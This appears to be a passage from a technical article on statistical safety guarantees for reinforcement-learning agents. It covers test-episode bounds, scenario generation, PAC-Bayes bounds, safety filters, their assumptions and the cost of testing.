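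Selection also makes the rule of three unreliable. An agent that fails in 14% of episodes has only a 5% chance of completing 20 without a violation. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one does is 40%. A researcher who applies the rule to the best-looking agent therefore has much less than the stated 95% confidence.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen agent again on new episodes. Over 100 episodes, an agent with a 5% violation rate has a 99.4% chance of at least one violation. Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for reward, where researchers choose settings using one set of seeds and report results only from new ones. They warn that if the search is noisy, researchers may choose a mediocre setting and then measure its performance very precisely. New seeds on the tuning task also don't show whether a method works on other tasks, so researchers need to test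 it in new environments as well before claiming that it generalizes.

A researcher who wants to use the original episodes can apply a stricter bound. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error, here 5%, by the number of agents tested. With ten agents and 20 clean episodes, the upper bound rises from 14% to 23%. GS and colleagues used this correction because they tested each agent under nine levels of noise. It changed the result for the Car robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which failed in 4.60% of episodes without noise. The corrected bound was 5.10%, just over the threshold, whereas an uncorrected bound would have been about 4.9%.

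### Scenarios generated near the edge of safety

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, combine a statistical bound with further training where the agent's safety is uncertain. The method has five steps:

1. Train an agent with PPO. Alongside it, train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image the agent sees into a few numbers and can turn such numbers back into an image.
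2. Run the trained agent many times and label each run safe or unsafe.
3. Draw two boundaries in the space of compressed images. The inner one encloses states from which the agent very probably stays safe, and the outer one is a more generous estimate.
4. Generate new states between the boundaries, where safety is uncertain. Find starting positions that lead to similar states.
5. Continue training from those positions, then calculate the bounds again.

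With a configurable simulator, an expert could instead start the agent directly in the generated states.

The boundaries are a form of barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates states considered safe from the rest. For N runs, k violations and a boundary with m adjustable numbers, the paper calculates a bound ε on the probability of violation:

ε = (k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N

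The chance that the bound is wrong should be at most δ. The experiments used N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, for a confidence of 99.9%. The term m − 1 penalizes flexibility, because a boundary with more adjustable numbers can fit the sampled runs by accident.

The formula simplifies a theorem from earlier work and appears too optimistic. With no violations and m = 1, it gives a bound of zero after any number of runs, while the theorem gives about 0.7% after 1,000. With 100 violations and m = 11, the formula gives about 15% and the theorem about 21%.

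Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on the four-legged Ant and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. They compared it with several other ways of continuing the training, including one that deliberately disturbs the agent. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of violation:

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| More ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |
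| More training with deliberate disturbances | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| More training on generated scenarios | 9–18% | 10–15% |

The generated scenarios gave the narrowest range and the lowest upper bound on both tasks, with average reward close to that of the best competing method. But bounds of 9% and 18% on the share of unsafe runs suggest that violations are common. Counting violations in 1,000 runs would give a similarly narrow range. The boundaries are useful mainly because they show where violations are likely and which situations the agent should practice.

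The guarantee assumes that every starting state is safe and that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled runs. The generated scenarios do not remove the second assumption, because the autoencoder learns only from states the agent has visited and produces variations on them. It cannot be expected to produce a new kind of hazard or a more slippery floor, and neither experiment tested the agent under changed physics.

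### A bound for unseen environments

PAC-Bayes theory gives a guarantee for new environments by treating each whole environment as one data point. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The designer starts with a probability distribution over policies, P₀, chosen before looking at the training environments. Training replaces it with a new distribution, P, that favors policies with low cost. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

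expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √((KL(P, P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

N is the number of training environments, and each run has a cost between 0 and 1. KL(P, P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies. A large move weakens the guarantee because the policies may have adapted to accidents of the training set. If the designer starts with 50 equally likely policies and training settles on one, KL is ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the last term then adds about 0.08 to the training cost.

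Majumdar and colleagues tested a slightly tighter version of the bound on a simulated robot driving among 20 to 40 cylinders. A collision cost 1, so the bound applies directly to the share of runs with a collision. They estimated the true rate in 100,000 further environments:

| Training environments | Upper bound on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
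| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More environments barely changed the robot's safety but made the guarantee much tighter. For a physical drone, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials. That result is consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it, because the 95% lower bound on the success rate in real trials is 72%.

The guarantee requires training environments drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version for when the distribution changes, and tested it on obstacles larger than those in training. With 5,000 training environments, it guaranteed a success rate of at least 80.3%, and the actual rate was about 92%. This version requires knowing how far the new distribution can differ from the old one. The researchers could calculate the difference because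 they had chosen both distributions, but a company sending a robot into unfamiliar buildings cannot calculate it.

PAC-Bayes is harder to apply to single steps of experience. The basic theory assumes bounded losses and independent data, and typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that allows for dependence between successive steps and gives informative results for SAC.

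### Filters that check every action

A safety filter checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces unsafe ones. The blocker in the gridworld experiments was a simple filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the agent to a state where future safety is no longer certain. A car heading for a wall is in such a state once it is too close to stop in time, before it hits anything.

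An agent trained with a perfect filter provably never becomes unsafe and can still achieve the best reward available to a safe agent. This is because the filter lets through every safe action and turns every unsafe action into a safe one, so the agent chooses among exactly the actions that a safe agent would have. This approach needs no Lagrange multiplier, and a bad learning rate can reduce reward without making the agent unsafe.

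Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with a simulated car on a goal task and a circle task. Both relied on a fallback policy that had learned to avoid danger. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop safely. Over five seeds, it had no violations during training on either task. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or ordinary SAC. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those baselines.

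The neural filter still needed tuning. Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and chose the one with the highest return and fewest violations, 0.4 on the goal task and 0.1 on the circle task. The fallback policy also needed 2 million training steps of its own, and the comparison includes only violations from the later stage, when the agent learned the task. The walls and pillars stayed in the same places, so the experiment did not test new layouts.

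The simulation-based filter depends on an accurate model of how the car moves. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the filter may approve an action from which the car cannot stop in time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that designers seldom know the relevant dynamics. Their method estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and allows only policies that are safe for all values in these ranges. This covers errors from limited data, but if the floor changes later, the true probabilities may fall outside the ranges.

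### The assumptions behind each guarantee

Every one of these guarantees applies only to the distribution or model it assumes:

| Evidence | What it supports | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| n clean test episodes | Violation rate below about 3/n | Episodes are independent and resemble deployment |
| Scenario bounds | A bound on unsafe runs and a map of uncertain states | Starting states are safe and runs in deployment resemble the sampled ones |
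| PAC-Bayes bound | A bound on average cost in new environments | Training environments are independent draws from the deployment distribution |
| Safety filter | No violations | The agent starts in a safe state and the filter's model stays correct |

In GS and colleagues' experiments, some changes in conditions mattered much more than others, and a test under normal conditions could not have shown which. The TRPO-Lagrangian agent that passed their test on the Point robot's goal task failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions, but in 38.9% when they added random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range. Changing the Car agent's mass and friction by up to 25% had little effect, and its failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%.

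Testing a method in held-out environments that differ in kind from the training environment is useful, though it does not guarantee that the method will work elsewhere. A failure identifies an assumption that the designer cannot rely on. Success is harder to interpret, because nobody can list every kind of change a robot might meet and sample from that list at random.

### The cost of testing

A practical objection is that few researchers have time for such tests. If an episode on a physical robot takes one minute, 30,000 episodes take 500 hours, or almost three weeks without a break. Researchers must start over whenever they change the policy.

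Rejecting a poor agent takes far fewer episodes than confirming a good one. An agent that violates the limit in 20% of episodes has only about a 1% chance of completing 20 without a violation. GS and colleagues suggest starting with a small sample and adding episodes only while the agent could still pass. This saves time, but a researcher who checks after every batch and stops at the first favorable bound is again selecting a lucky result. The confidence level has to account for the repeated checks.

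Fast simulators also shorten testing. Each of Majumdar and colleagues' obstacle runs took about 0.01 seconds, so 30,000 would take five minutes on one processor. Simulators that render images or model complex contact are slower, though graphics processors can speed them up. Engineers still need some trials on the physical robot, and the rule of three applies to those trials separately.

Engineers can search for failures instead of sampling situations at random. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests of robot policies near the boundary where a policy succeeds half the time, then estimates the risk of failure for other conditions. This uses fewer trials on situations that are clearly easy or hopeless. However, a condition that causes a collision once in 1,000 runs may be far from the 50% boundary and still be unacceptable.

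A targeted search deliberately picks difficult cases, so its share of failures can't be taken as the failure rate in deployment. To estimate that rate, engineers have to weight each case by how often it occurs in use or test a separate random sample. For a rare event, such as a child running into the road, they may have no reliable estimate of its frequency.
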